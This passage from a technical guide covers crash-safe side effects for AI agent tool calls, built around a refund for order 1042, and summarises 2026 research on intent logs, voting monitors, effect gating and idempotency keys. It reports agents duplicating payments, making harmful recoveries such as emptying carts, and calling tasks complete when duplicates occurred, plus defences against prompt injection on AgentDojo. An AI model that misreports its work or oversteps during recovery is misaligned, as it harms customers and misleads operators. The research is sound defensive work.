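Temporal and Restate record progress on a separate server. A step that changes the shop's database can therefore apply the change twice unless it saves its own identifier in the same transaction. In 2024, Morling saw the extra server and the dependence on one framework's library as obstacles to wider use.

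A common objection is that durable execution assumes a control flow fixed in advance, whereas an agent's model chooses each step as it goes. A fixed list of steps would indeed be useless for the support agent. But replay only requires the program to take the same path again when it receives the same saved results. An agent loop meets this condition if the framework saves the model's replies too:

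```python
while True:
    reply = step(call_model, history)        # saved
    if reply.is_final:
        break
    result = step(run_tool, reply.tool_call) # saved
    history += [reply, result]
```

Suppose the agent has read the ticket, looked up order 1042 and refunded it, and the process then crashes. On restart, the framework returns the saved replies and tool results, so the loop goes through the same three steps without calling the model or the refund service. It calls the model again only for the fourth step. If the process had crashed before the framework saved a reply, the model might choose a different step the second time, but this does no harm because no tool had acted on the lost reply.

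Frameworks were running agents this way by 2025. Temporal's integration with OpenAI's Agents SDK runs model calls as saved steps, and the agent library Pydantic AI can use Temporal or DBOS. The objection is therefore wrong as a general claim, but it does point to a practical problem. Developers have to be careful when they change the loop while old runs are unfinished, because if a new version adds a step before the refund, the saved results no longer match the program. An agent that waits two days for a manager's approval is much more likely to have this problem than a request that lasts a second.

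Automatic retries are a greater danger for agents. If a block of code failed halfway, as in the runs Trofimov and Novikov examined, a durable execution framework would treat the whole block as one failed step and might run it again from the top, repeating the finished writes without the model deciding to. A team should turn off automatic retries for any tool that changes data, unless the tool recognises repeated requests.

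Replay also restores results the agent read before the crash, which may be out of date. If the process is down for two hours and a colleague refunds order 1042 in the meantime, the agent resumes with a saved status of `paid`. The `WHERE status = 'paid'` condition still protects the row from this stale read, so every tool that changes data should have a similar condition.

### Choosing between them

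For order 1042, the outbox is still the best default because it needs only the database and the agent can read the refund immediately. Durable execution is worth adding when the agent's work has many steps or long waits. All the approaches below leave the payment provider outside the transaction. The table assumes that subscribers discard repeated events.

| Approach | Must be running to accept the refund | What the agent can read after the reply | What a crash can leave | Best suited to |
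|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbox | Database | The new status | A late or repeated event | Most agent tools that change data |
| Listen to yourself | Broker, and the database for any checks | Possibly the old status | A late change to the row, or a refund that the runtime believes failed | Long jobs whose results nobody reads at once |
| Event sourcing | Event store | The new status, from the events themselves | A late or repeated delivery to subscribers | Systems that need the full history anyway |
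| Two-phase commit | Database, broker and coordinator | The new status | Locked rows or a blocked partition until recovery | Systems that both support it and cannot tolerate a lasting mismatch |
| Change capture on business tables | Database | The new status | A late or repeated event, often without the agent's identity | Software that a team cannot modify |
| Dapr's outbox | Database and broker | The new status | A late or repeated event | Teams that already use Dapr |
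| Durable execution with DBOS | Database with the checkpoints | The new status, once that step has committed | An unfinished workflow that resumes and may repeat outside calls | Agent work with many steps or long waits |

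## Recording an agent's tool call before it runs

An outbox can't cover the payment of 80 euros or the email to the customer, because neither shares a transaction with the shop's database. Both calls therefore have to be recorded before they run, as actions the agent intends to take.

### Four steps around the payment

The program that sends the request to the outside system should keep the record. For the payment, that is the refund service. For a tool that contacts a mail server directly, it is the agent runtime. The procedure is the same for both:

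1. Write an intent record, a durable entry stating what the agent is about to do.
2. Wait for the store to confirm that the entry is durable. Without that confirmation, refuse the call.
3. Send the call.
4. Write an outcome record, a later entry stating what happened to the call.

The refund service can commit both records together with its changes to the order:

```sql
-- Before the call
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refund_pending'
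 WHERE id = 1042 AND status = 'paid';
-- If this changed no row: roll back and refuse the call.
INSERT INTO action_intents (action_id, run_id, idempotency_key, request)
VALUES ('act-5521', 'run-310', 'refund-act-5521',
        '{"orderId": 1042, "amountCents": 8000, "currency": "EUR"}');
COMMIT;

-- The service now calls the payment provider, with no transaction open.

-- After the provider's reply
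BEGIN;
INSERT INTO action_outcomes (action_id, result, provider_reference)
VALUES ('act-5521', 'succeeded', 'rf-20417');
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
 WHERE id = 1042 AND status = 'refund_pending';
-- Insert the OrderRefunded event into the outbox here, as before.
COMMIT;
```

The new status `refund_pending` stops a second agent from starting another refund while the first call is under way. If the provider refuses the refund, the service records the outcome as `rejected` and sets the order back to `paid`. The outcome is a separate row because the action log is append-only.

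If the service keeps one transaction open for the whole procedure, a crash after the money has moved also rolls back the intent record. Publishing an event inside a transaction fails for the same reason. Many logging libraries return as soon as the entry is in a memory buffer, so the call can go out before its record reaches the disk. If the connection drops during the first commit, the service should look up `act-5521` before it sends anything.

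| Moment of the crash | Intent record | Money | Outcome record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record is durable | none | not moved | none |
| After the intent record, before the provider acts | present | not moved | none |
| After the provider acts, before the outcome record | present | moved | none |
| After the outcome record | present | moved | present |

The procedure ensures the first property from the opening section, that no effect occurs without an earlier or simultaneous durable record. It does not ensure the second, that every record eventually gets a known outcome. As with the broker earlier, the shop's own records look the same whether it crashes just before or just after the provider acts. *L3M* (2026), which describes an agent runtime that stores its records before anything they authorise leaves the process, reports the same limit. The next section covers how to settle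 such calls.

Recording each call before it runs adds one durable write per call. L3M reduces this overhead by storing all the records of a step together before starting the calls they authorise, so calls that the model requests in the same turn can share a write. Calls that only read data need no intent record. For calls that change something, the runtime has to fail closed, refusing to run the call if it can't store the intent record. The agent therefore can't issue refunds, for example, while the store for intent records is down.

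### Recording the request that was actually sent

An intent record needs most of the fields in the agent's outbox entry, including the identifiers, the earlier value and the authority. It also needs the idempotency key, because a retry after a crash has to use the same key.

The arguments need more care because the call the model emits may differ from the one that runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) traced calls through ten agent runtimes and found that all ten changed a call between the model and the program. A judge that saw only the call and its result attributed 95.1% of the production failures to the model, although the path between the model and the program had caused more than half. The paper's remedy either delivers a call in a form the faulty stage can't alter or refuses it. This recovered 79.2% of the failures in which a call had changed.

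An intent record written right after the model's reply could contain a refund of 80 euros while the provider receives a different amount, because software between them can change the request. The last program before the provider should write the record and store the outgoing request beside the model's original one. Anyone who investigates a wrong refund can then tell whether the model or the software made the mistake.

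### LogAct, a log that drives the agent

At Meta, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, extended this procedure to the agent's whole loop. They split the agent into components that communicate through a shared append-only log. For order 1042, a step goes like this:

1. The driver calls the model, then appends the model's output and an intention, here to refund 80 euros.
2. Voters read the intention, check it and append votes. A voter can be a fixed rule or another language model.
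3. The decider reads the votes and appends either a commit or an abort.
4. The executor reads the commit, makes the call and appends a result, which starts the next step.

A commit in LogAct gives permission to run an action, unlike a commit in a database. The other entry types are model input, mail (messages from users or other agents) and policy (changes to the voting rules). The log controls who may append each type. Because the executor runs code that a model wrote, it can't append votes or commits, which prevents it from approving its own actions.

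The intention serves as the intent record and the result as the outcome record. In normal operation, only one intention is under way at a time, so a crash leaves at most one to investigate, but the agent can't run separate intentions in parallel. Whether the record is durable depends on the storage. Balakrishnan and colleagues built one version of the log in memory, which offers the same functions as the others but isn't durable at all. They built another in SQLite, which survives a reboot but not the loss of the machine, and another on a remote key-value store.

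Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is closed-source, so the researchers connected it through pre-execution hooks, which are functions that run before each tool call. The hook writes to the log and waits for a voter's response. They describe this as a bare minimum integration, in which the driver and the executor aren't separated. A hook that runs before the call can record the intention but not the result, so a team that copies this approach also needs a hook that runs after the call.

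The researchers measured the overhead with Meta's in-house runtime rather than with Claude Code. An agent wrote, compiled and ran a small C program, which took about 30 seconds and produced about 80 kilobytes of log. The system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model, accounted for 70 of these. Waiting for the model took most of the time, even when the log was on a geographically distributed store. At an invented volume of 10,000 such tasks a day, the log would grow by

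10,000 tasks × 80 kilobytes = 800 megabytes a day,

or about 100 megabytes if the system prompt were stored only once.

Recording an intention takes little time, but checking it takes longer. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voters on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. With an older model, a rule-based voter raised the average task time from 6.7 to 10.6 seconds, and adding a second voter based on a language model raised it to 12.2. Both setups cut the share of successful attacks from 48.2% to 1.4%. The rules alone also blocked much legitimate work, reducing task success from 81.4% to 49.5%, but adding the second voter brought it back up to 78.4%. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had a model derive the rules from the unprotected agent's runs on the same benchmark.

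### When the agent needs the answer for its next step

An outbox suits accounting, which can book the refund a second later. The agent often can't wait, because it needs the payment result before it emails the customer, and the email should include the provider's reference number. If the payment call goes through an outbox, the runtime has three options.

The runtime can block until the relay reports the outcome. The agent then receives the real result, but a relay that polls every half second adds an average of 250 milliseconds before it finds the entry, and other messages may be ahead of it. A timeout is more dangerous than the delay. If the runtime times out after ten seconds and reports a failure, the relay may still send the refund a second later, so the runtime has to cancel the entry before it reports anything. It is usually simpler for the refund service to send the call itself once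 the intent record is durable.

The runtime can also answer "queued" at once, so the agent can go on with other work. As with the "accepted" reply in the listen-to-yourself pattern, a model that misreads this answer may tell the customer that the shop has already paid the refund. The outcome still has to reach the agent later. LogAct's mail entries could carry it, since the driver includes any waiting mail in the next request to the model. If the agent has finished by then, a failed refund has to go to a person.

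As a third option, the runtime can hold the effects until the task ends, check them together and then release them. This gives the most control, but no later step can use their results.

| Option | What the agent receives | Can the next step use the result? | How long the runtime can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block until the relay reports | The result | Yes | Until the relay sends the call |
| Answer "queued" | A receipt | Only once the outcome arrives | Until the relay sends the call |
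| Hold until the task ends | A receipt | No | Until the end of the task |

For order 1042, the agent should wait for the payment call to finish and hold the email until then. The email then contains the correct reference number and goes out only if the refund succeeded.

### Cancelling an effect before and after its release

A held email is a row in a database that the shop controls, so the runtime can cancel it with certainty:

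```sql
UPDATE held_effects SET state = 'cancelled'
 WHERE action_id = 'act-5523' AND state = 'held';
```

The relay must claim the row with a similar `UPDATE` from `held` to `sending`, and commit that claim before it contacts the mail server. The database lets only one of the two updates succeed. If the cancellation changed one row, the email has not been sent and won't be. If it changed no row, the relay claimed the row first and the email may be on its way. The relay uses the `state` column as working data, and each change of state is recorded as a new entry in the action log.

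After the release, the shop can only make up for the first effect by adding a second, which engineers call compensation. A customer who receives a correcting email still remembers the wrong one, and the customer's bank may decline a new charge to recover the 80 euros. Compensation also has its own intent and outcome records, and it can fail like any other call.

### Which effects can wait

Holding everything would leave the agent working from receipts alone. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore sort effects by whether someone can undo them and whether the runtime can delay them:

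- Reversible effects, such as a database write or a refundable booking, run at once. If the task fails, Atomix compensates for them in reverse order.
- Bufferable effects, such as writes to local files, wait until the task commits, and the agent receives an acknowledgement that they are staged.
- Irreversible effects, such as emails and transfers, also wait, and the agent receives a "queued" acknowledgement.
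- An optional class covers services with a known outcome for repeated requests, such as payment interfaces that accept idempotency keys. These calls run at once, without a custom compensation handler.

The refund may not belong in the optional class. An idempotency key stops the provider from paying twice, but it doesn't bring the money back if a later step fails. The team should ask whether the agent could still learn something that makes the refund wrong, for example that the order belongs to a different customer. If so, the agent should check that first, or the runtime should hold the payment.

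Atomix groups related calls into a transaction and releases the held ones only when no call in the group is still running and no earlier work on the same resources is outstanding. If another agent has changed order 1042 in the meantime, the first agent's plan is based on outdated data, so Atomix aborts the transaction and tries again. It never sends the email held during the aborted attempt.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate with 500 emails that should not go out, for instance because a tool had failed or another plan had been chosen. Atomix released none of them. An approach that relies on compensation leaked 400, and one that restores a checkpoint and replays the work leaked 200. In a matching test, every approach delivered all 500 valid emails. Two simpler mechanisms that also hold emails back leaked none, so the result supports holding emails back in general more than it supports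 Atomix. The researchers estimate that those two mechanisms take 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Atomix leaked 300 of the 500 emails in a test that deliberately gave them the wrong class. The gate depends on each tool having the correct label, and a missing or wrong label produces no error until an email goes out.

Atomix has a less clear advantage in finishing tasks despite faults. The researchers tested this on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, giving each call a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, checkpoint replay completed 16, and the other approaches completed at most two. The researchers built their own versions of all the competing approaches, and Atomix is a prototype that runs in a single process.

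Holding two tool calls until the end also can't make their release atomic. Atomix still sends the refund and the email one after the other, so the payment provider may accept the refund and the mail server may then reject the email on every attempt. Atomix records this as a partial commit and reports it to the operator. The refund should go first, since a refund without an email is much easier to repair than an email about a refund that never happened.

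### Checking the whole task before release

Tool calls that look harmless one at a time can cause harm together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage, reads logs containing a secret key and posts a summary of them to a team chat. The summary may reveal the key. Cordon tracks which results the agent derived from which earlier ones, makes file changes in a separate copy and holds external actions until the whole task has passed its checks.

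The held actions are in what Chen and colleagues call an effect outbox. For the email about order 1042, an entry would contain:

- the sink, meaning the destination, here the customer's address;
- a reference to the payload, the text of the email;
- a reference to the lineage, the earlier results behind the text, such as the ticket and the provider's reply;
- the state of the authority, for example whether a required approval has arrived;
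- an idempotency key for the release;
- the release status.

The status shows whether an effect is pending, released, aborted or manually recovered. After a crash, Cordon leaves pending effects pending. If it may already have dispatched an effect, it resends it only if it has evidence that the dispatch failed. The lineage is worth recording in any action log because, if an email states the wrong amount, a reader can trace the number to the result the model took it from.

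For the main test, Chen and colleagues combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk to make 45 risky workflows. A plain agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all of them, while adapted versions of the existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26.

The comparison favours Cordon in ways these totals don't show. Each workflow tests one kind of defence, so 14 is not what a company would achieve by using several together. The researchers also designed the workflows around the risks that Cordon checks for. Every workflow was risky, so a system that blocked everything would also score 45. Two benchmarks of ordinary tasks show that Cordon does not do this. Success rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on a subset of τ-bench, a difference within measurement variance, and stayed at 100% on a subset of Terminal-Bench.

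Chen and colleagues also claim that Cordon shortens the average task by 24.6% to 27.9%. That figure leaves out the time spent waiting for approvals. Their own table with the waiting included gives a different picture:

| Mode | Average task time | Calls to the model, all 45 workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 25.55 s | 162 |
| Cordon, approvals granted | 31.35 s | 119 |
| Cordon, approvals refused | 23.64 s | 125 |
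| Cordon, mixed | 31.12 s | 127 |

With approvals granted, tasks took 22.7% longer than with the plain agent. Cordon's own processing accounted for 22% to 23% of the time excluding approval waits, or a little over four seconds per workflow. Most of the saving comes from risky runs that Cordon stopped early while the plain agent kept calling the model. Harmless tasks, such as refunding an honest customer, don't offer that saving and will probably take longer, though the researchers give no timings for the ordinary benchmarks.

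### Letting the agent only propose changes

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) proposes an architecture in which the agent has no write permission. The agent returns a JSON document with proposed file changes. An orchestrator, which is a program without a model, checks the document against a schema and a list of permitted folders, stores the events and applies the changes. A shop could handle refunds the same way, with the model proposing a refund of 80 euros and a fixed program deciding whether to pay it.

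Dos Santos Filho states that the event must be recorded before any irreversible effect, but the list of the orchestrator's steps puts the file write before the append to the log. A crash between those two steps would leave a changed file with no event in the log. Someone may be able to repair the file by comparing it with an earlier version, but if a payment were handled in the same order, a crash would leave no record that the money had moved.

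The two case studies don't settle the matter. In one, agents built a landing page in 9 tasks with 49 events. In the other, they completed 31 of 50 tasks on a clinical dashboard with 86 events. The dashboard's log left out file writes because dos Santos Filho thinks readers can infer them from the entries for starting and completing a task. Both projects passed an automatic check that replays the log and compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. The hash covers the task list but not file contents, so the check would pass even if a file differed from what the agent had proposed.

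ESAA's schema also requires the agent's document to include the idempotency key. For a refund, the runtime should generate the key, because a model that repeats a request may write a different key.

### What the tools must supply, and calls that run code

| Design | What it requires of each tool |
|---|---|
| LogAct | No description of effects, but safe recovery needs interfaces that tolerate repeated calls, or some way to shut out the old executor |
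| Atomix | An adapter that names the affected resources, the class of effect and an idempotency key, with compensation where possible |
| Cordon | A declaration of what the tool reads and writes, its outside effects and the approvals it needs |
| ESAA | Changes that fit into patches to files in permitted folders |

Some errors in these descriptions do more harm than others. In Atomix, an adapter that names too many resources only makes agents wait for each other, but one that named too few led to conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials. When a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon either rejects it or records a violation. For refunds, a team should require rejection.

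All four designs also depend on calls going through the runtime, a weakness discussed in a later section. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) sets the same rule for a similar runtime, but nothing there enforces it before the code runs.

An intent record is most useful when the call names its effect, as a refund of 80 euros for order 1042 does. Many agents instead write a short program and have the runtime execute it:

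```python
for order in find_orders(status="disputed"):
    refund(order.id, order.amount)
```

The record of this call is durable and is written before any refund, so the design strictly meets the first property. But the record doesn't contain the number 1042, the amount or even how many refunds to expect, because these depend on the data when the program runs. After a crash, there may be one intent record and anywhere from zero to several hundred refunds. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to undo or redo the work of such code.

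For files, Cordon gets around this by running the command on a copy of the workspace, then comparing the copy with the original. In one test, a routine-looking helper command added a line to an SSH configuration file, which controls remote access to a machine. Nothing in the request indicated this write, but the comparison revealed it and Cordon blocked it. Larger workspaces take longer to copy. To save time, Cordon leaves some busy folders out of its snapshots, such as the one where Git stores its history, so the comparison would presumably miss changes there.

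A payment provider can't be copied this way. Cordon blocks network access by default, and where a tool needs it, a proxy limits the program to approved hosts and records its requests. For refunds, it is better to have the program's `refund` function call back to the runtime, which writes a separate intent record for each order before it contacts the provider. The program should not have the provider's credentials or any other way to reach it. The outer record then preserves the agent's plan, and the inner records list the orders and amounts someone would need to reverse the refunds.

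## Settling calls whose outcome is unknown

Suppose the refund service has stored the intent record for `act-5521` and asked the payment provider to return 80 euros. No reply comes within 30 seconds, so the service stops waiting. The log now holds an intent record without an outcome record. This is an ambiguous outcome, meaning the service can't determine whether the call took effect. If the service crashes right after sending the request, it is in the same position when it restarts.

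### What may have happened to the refund

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes five possibilities, which for the refund are:

- The provider never executed the request, for example because the network lost it.
- The provider executed it, but the reply got lost.
- The request is still in flight, perhaps in a queue, and the provider will execute it later.
- The provider executed part of it, which can happen if one request covers several refunds.
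- The provider executed it twice, because the network software delivered it twice.

In the first three cases, the service gets the same timeout. If it then queries the provider for the refunds on order 1042 (a read-back), the result may show that the refund went through. But an empty result could mean that the request was lost or is still in flight. A partly executed batch can also end in a timeout, and a read-back shows which refunds are missing. Double delivery is harder to notice because the service receives an ordinary success reply, which doesn't prompt a read-back.

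Some error messages, like timeouts, leave the outcome of a call unknown. *Advanced error handling*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, advises treating a status 500 reply (a server error) as indeterminate, since the operation may have had effects anyway.

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov identify three unsafe reactions to an unknown outcome. The service can send the refund again and perhaps pay twice. It can assume success and tell the customer about a refund that may never have been made. Or it can try to undo a refund that may never have happened. Unlike a system in a two-phase commit, the service has no coordinator to report the outcome later, so the outcome stays unknown until the provider offers a way to establish it.

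Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out how many effects each reaction leaves. For the refund, the numbers are:

| Reaction | Never executed | Still in flight | Executed, but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the original key | 1 refund | 1 refund | 1 refund |
| Send again with a new key | 1 refund | 2 refunds | 2 refunds |
| Wait or stop, with no later action | 0 refunds | 1 refund | 1 refund |

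A retry with a new key can turn out well by luck, so a correct final balance doesn't prove that the retry was safe. Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if a valid idempotency key protects it, or if there is proof that the original attempt has ended without an effect and can't have one later.

### A refund that lands after the retry

Assume that the customer paid 200 euros for order 1042, so the provider would accept a second refund of 80. The service uses no key, but it does check before it retries:

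| Time | What the service does | What the provider does | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops waiting for a reply | Holds the original request in a queue | 0 |
| 10 s | Looks for the refund and finds none | Answers correctly | 0 |
| 15 s | Sends the refund again and receives a success reply | Pays 80 euros | 1 |
| 90 s | Has already recorded the refund as successful | Executes the original request | 2 |

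The service checked first and the provider's answer was accurate, yet the customer receives 160 euros. Meanwhile, the action log shows one successful refund.

Li proves that checking alone can't prevent a duplicate refund. Suppose a policy decides only from what it can observe, and always completes the refund within some time T if the provider never executed the original request. When the provider never executed it, the policy must resend the request by time T, because nothing else can complete the refund. If the original request is instead still in flight and will execute after a delay longer than T plus the read-back's lag, the policy observes the same things until it retries. It therefore resends the request here too, and the original request later produces a second refund.

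Andreakis's proof, described earlier, was about a recovery rule that reads only the sending side. Reading the receiving side doesn't help here either, because the provider's list of refunds doesn't include requests that are still waiting.

A policy can avoid the duplicate by giving up the guarantee that the action will finish, for instance by stopping to ask a person. It can also wait, if the provider guarantees that no request stays in flight longer than some bound. Once both that bound and the read-back's lag have passed, an empty read-back is conclusive. Li notes that few APIs document such a bound.

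Idempotency keys remove the need to wait. Li's second proposition is that sending the same request with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives produces exactly one effect in all five cases. This holds if the provider executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The proof is that every copy of the request has the same key, so at most one copy takes effect, and the service keeps sending until it knows that one has.

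In the timeline, the provider would pay 80 euros for the retry at 15 seconds. At 90 seconds it would recognise the key on the original request and pay nothing. This works only if the first request already had the key, because the provider can't connect the retry to the original if the service adds a key after the timeout.

### What models do when the reply is missing

Li tested agents on such faults in LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services that include billing, email and software deployment. The sandbox injects a fault into a chosen write, and a grader compares a ledger of the actual effects with what the task required. The grader counts a duplicate even if the agent later undoes it. The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine recent models in a minimal runtime and three production ones: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

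For the six strongest models in the minimal runtime, the share of episodes with a duplicate depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Episodes with a duplicate | Can an immediate read-back settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write executed, reply lost | 0.5% | Yes |
| Write executed, but the service returned error 500 | 8% | Yes |
| Write still in flight after the timeout | 56% | No |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | No, and no error prompts the agent to look |

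Two weaker models duplicated the write in 18% of the lost-reply episodes and 47% of those with a misleading error. A better model therefore helps a great deal when a read-back can show whether the write happened. When the write was still in flight, GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate at 25%, while the other five strong models ranged from 46% to 72%. In one of its successful runs, Astra asked the on-call operator instead of publishing a post again.

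All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating an in-flight write produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a read-back with a documented lag, and they waited out that lag starting from the error. They should have counted from when the write executed, but they couldn't know when that was.

Agents even did better without a read-back than with one. When a tool offered no way to check a call's outcome, the strong models asked the operator in 87% of episodes and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could check, they relied on the result and duplicated the action in about 30%. However, the operator in LIMBO always knew the outcome and answered within 15 simulated minutes, and a real support desk may do worse.

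To test keys, Li changed the services to accept a key on every write that wasn't already safe to repeat. Four models then attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of in-flight writes that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry. This is strong evidence for keys, because the tasks and faults stayed the same and only the tools differed.

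The choice of runtime made little difference, but when a layer below the model silently repeated failed calls, the share of tasks completed without any duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues instead propose a wrapper that checks before it retries, and they report far fewer duplicates with it. Li's version of that wrapper helped the weakest of four models slightly and the other three not at all, probably because those three already checked before retrying.

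The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. A runtime should therefore build its final report from the outcome records, not from the agent's summary.

Li injected all these faults, so the percentages don't measure how often such faults occur in practice. Li also told the agent in every task to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a read-back can settle. A support agent without such an instruction may do worse than the main results suggest.

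### Making and keeping an idempotency key

The program that writes the intent record should create the key at the same time and store it in the record, as the refund service did with `refund-act-5521`. Every attempt then uses the stored key, even after a restart. Stripe's client libraries can generate keys for their own automatic retries, but Stripe tells developers to generate and store the key themselves if the application retries across separate library calls or restarts.

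The service should also resend the stored request unchanged. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the API returns an error if a request reuses an idempotency key with different parameters. If a model reworded its arguments between attempts, the retry would return an error instead of the earlier result, even with the correct key.

Developers sometimes compute the key from the request itself, by hashing the arguments. This removes the need to store anything, but it fails when the model words a retry differently:

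```json
{"orderId": 1042, "amountCents": 8000, "reason": "Lamp arrived damaged"}
{"orderId": 1042, "amountCents": 8000, "reason": "Damaged lamp on arrival"}
```

Both lines describe the same refund, but their hashes differ, so the provider pays twice. The tianpan.co blog post *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* argues that older retry schemes assumed a caller that repeats its request byte for byte. When a model retries, it generates the request again from a conversation that now includes the error, so its text can change.

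*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposed framework for business software, computes the key from selected fields only. If a key repeats within 24 hours, the default window, the framework returns the saved result of the first call. Leaving out `reason` would make the two requests above match. But suppose the customer bought two lamps for 80 euros each in one order and both arrived damaged. The agent refunds one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Because the order number and amount are the same, the framework returns the morning's result without issuing the second refund. The agent reads that the refund succeeded, but the customer is still owed 80 euros.

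Adding the hour to the hash doesn't solve this. A retry at 11:00 of a call from 10:59 gets a new key, while two separate refunds intended within the same hour still share one. The arguments don't indicate whether the agent means the same refund or another one.

tianpan.co recommends a key made from the run, the step and the tool, such as `run-310:4:refund_order`. The two lamps then get different keys, and a runtime that repeats step 4 gets the same key again. However, if the model reads the timeout message and decides to issue a new call, the runtime may count that as step 5. The second request then has its own key, just as it would have its own `actionId`.

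While the outcome of `act-5521` is unknown, the service must refuse any other refund on order 1042, which the status `refund_pending` already enforces. For a tool without such a status, the runtime can search for an open intent record with the same tool and target, and hold the new call if it finds one. Comparing contents is safe here because a false match only delays a call and doesn't make the runtime report a refund that never happened.

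Sometimes business data provides a better identifier. Stripe suggests deriving an idempotency key from an object such as a shopping cart. If the shop never refunds an item twice, the key can be `refund-1042-item-2`, which stays the same however often the model issues the call. Each lamp has its own item number and so its own key. A shop that allows several partial refunds on one item can't use this scheme.

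Models shouldn't choose keys, or preferably even see them. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a timeout, the valid original key and a second key that didn't belong to the operation. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The other two models chose correctly every time. The test used four artificial software tasks, and the second label was misleading enough to encourage the mistake, but a runtime that attaches keys itself avoids the risk with no drawback.

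### When a key stops protecting the call

Providers keep idempotency keys for a limited time. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the first version of its API and for 30 days in the second. The billing company Chargebee keeps them for only 30 minutes, according to its *Idempotent requests*. Once a key has expired, a retry with the same key can start a new payment.

A service that goes down on Friday evening and restarts on Monday morning therefore can't simply resend everything it finds. If the intents table also has a `created_at` column, a recovery process can select the refunds that are still safe to repeat:

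```sql
SELECT i.action_id, i.idempotency_key, i.request
  FROM action_intents i
 WHERE i.created_at > now() - interval '23 hours'
   AND NOT EXISTS (
     SELECT 1 FROM action_outcomes o
      WHERE o.action_id = i.action_id);
```

The service writes the intent record before it sends anything, so counting from `created_at` is conservative. The spare hour leaves time for the last attempt to arrive. The query may also return a refund that another process is still waiting for. Stripe then returns status 409 while the first request is running, and the service should wait and retry with the same key.

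For older requests, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The service should look up the refund and check Stripe's notifications, known as webhooks. If the outcome is still unclear, the developer should contact Stripe's support before trying again.

Repeating a request within the window doesn't always settle it either. The first version of Stripe's interface saves an error 500 like any other response and returns it on every retry, even if Stripe later completes or repairs the operation. This doesn't meet the second proposition's requirement that repeats return the original outcome. The key still prevents a second payment, but the service has to get the result another way.

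The read-back and the webhooks are more useful if the service can identify its own refund. Stripe recommends putting a local identifier in an object's metadata when creating it. If the refund's metadata includes `act-5521`, the service can match the refund with certainty. If the service searches only for "80 euros on order 1042", it may find someone else's refund of the same amount and close the wrong record.

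### Recoveries that cause harm without repeating anything

A key stops a repeated call, but an agent recovering from an error can do other damage. The half-completed blocks of code in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* are examples, although the database showed which writes had completed, so their outcomes were known.

Trofimov and Novikov searched 13,988 recorded AppWorld runs and found 1,897 failed blocks with at least one write before the failing line. In 70.6% of these, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same writes again. To find out which recoveries did harm, they replayed a sample and saved the database at three points: before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. Comparing the first two snapshots confirmed that the block was half-completed. The changes between the second and third showed what the recovery had done, and two language models judged whether the task allowed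 it. One of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and every case labelled harmful.

They sampled 100 blocks from 1,403 by models released before 2025 and another 100 from 514 by newer models. Each sampled block from the older group therefore stands for 14.03 blocks, and each from the newer group for 5.14. Among the half-completed blocks with a clear verdict, 18 of 61 recoveries in the older group and 12 of 82 in the newer one did harm. The estimate for the whole collection is

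(18 × 14.03 + 12 × 5.14) ÷ (61 × 14.03 + 82 × 5.14) ≈ 24.6%.

The researchers also tested a simple monitor, which raises an alarm if the next block calls a creating or accumulating function that the failed block had already completed. The sample had 51 harmful recoveries, including cases where the snapshots couldn't confirm a half-completed block. The monitor found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries. Most of the cases it missed were deletions or new, wrong writes, which a search for repeats can't find because no earlier call resembles them. In some, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run, and in others it ordered a product nobody had asked for.

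In the same recordings, keys computed from the call's arguments would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 confirmed harmful recoveries. But they would also have matched writes that the task required in 30 episodes, most of which involved no harm. For example, an agent had cleared the cart and needed to add the same product again.

In a pilot with 17 episodes, letting the model supply the identifiers didn't measurably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier after rewriting the code. The agents in LIMBO usually kept their keys. This doesn't contradict the pilot, which used a single small model and required its agents to carry identifiers over into rewritten programs.

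Trofimov and Novikov conclude that runtimes should limit what an agent may write during recovery. For the support agent, the runtime could first list each call in the failed block as succeeded, failed or unknown. Until the agent has dealt with that list, it could read data freely but would need approval to delete anything or to change an order that the block hadn't touched. The study didn't test such a limit.

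### A procedure for each kind of tool

When a call ends without a clear outcome, the service first leaves the intent record open and refuses new calls on the same order. What it does next depends on the tool:

| What the tool offers | What the service does | When it stops and asks a person |
|---|---|---|
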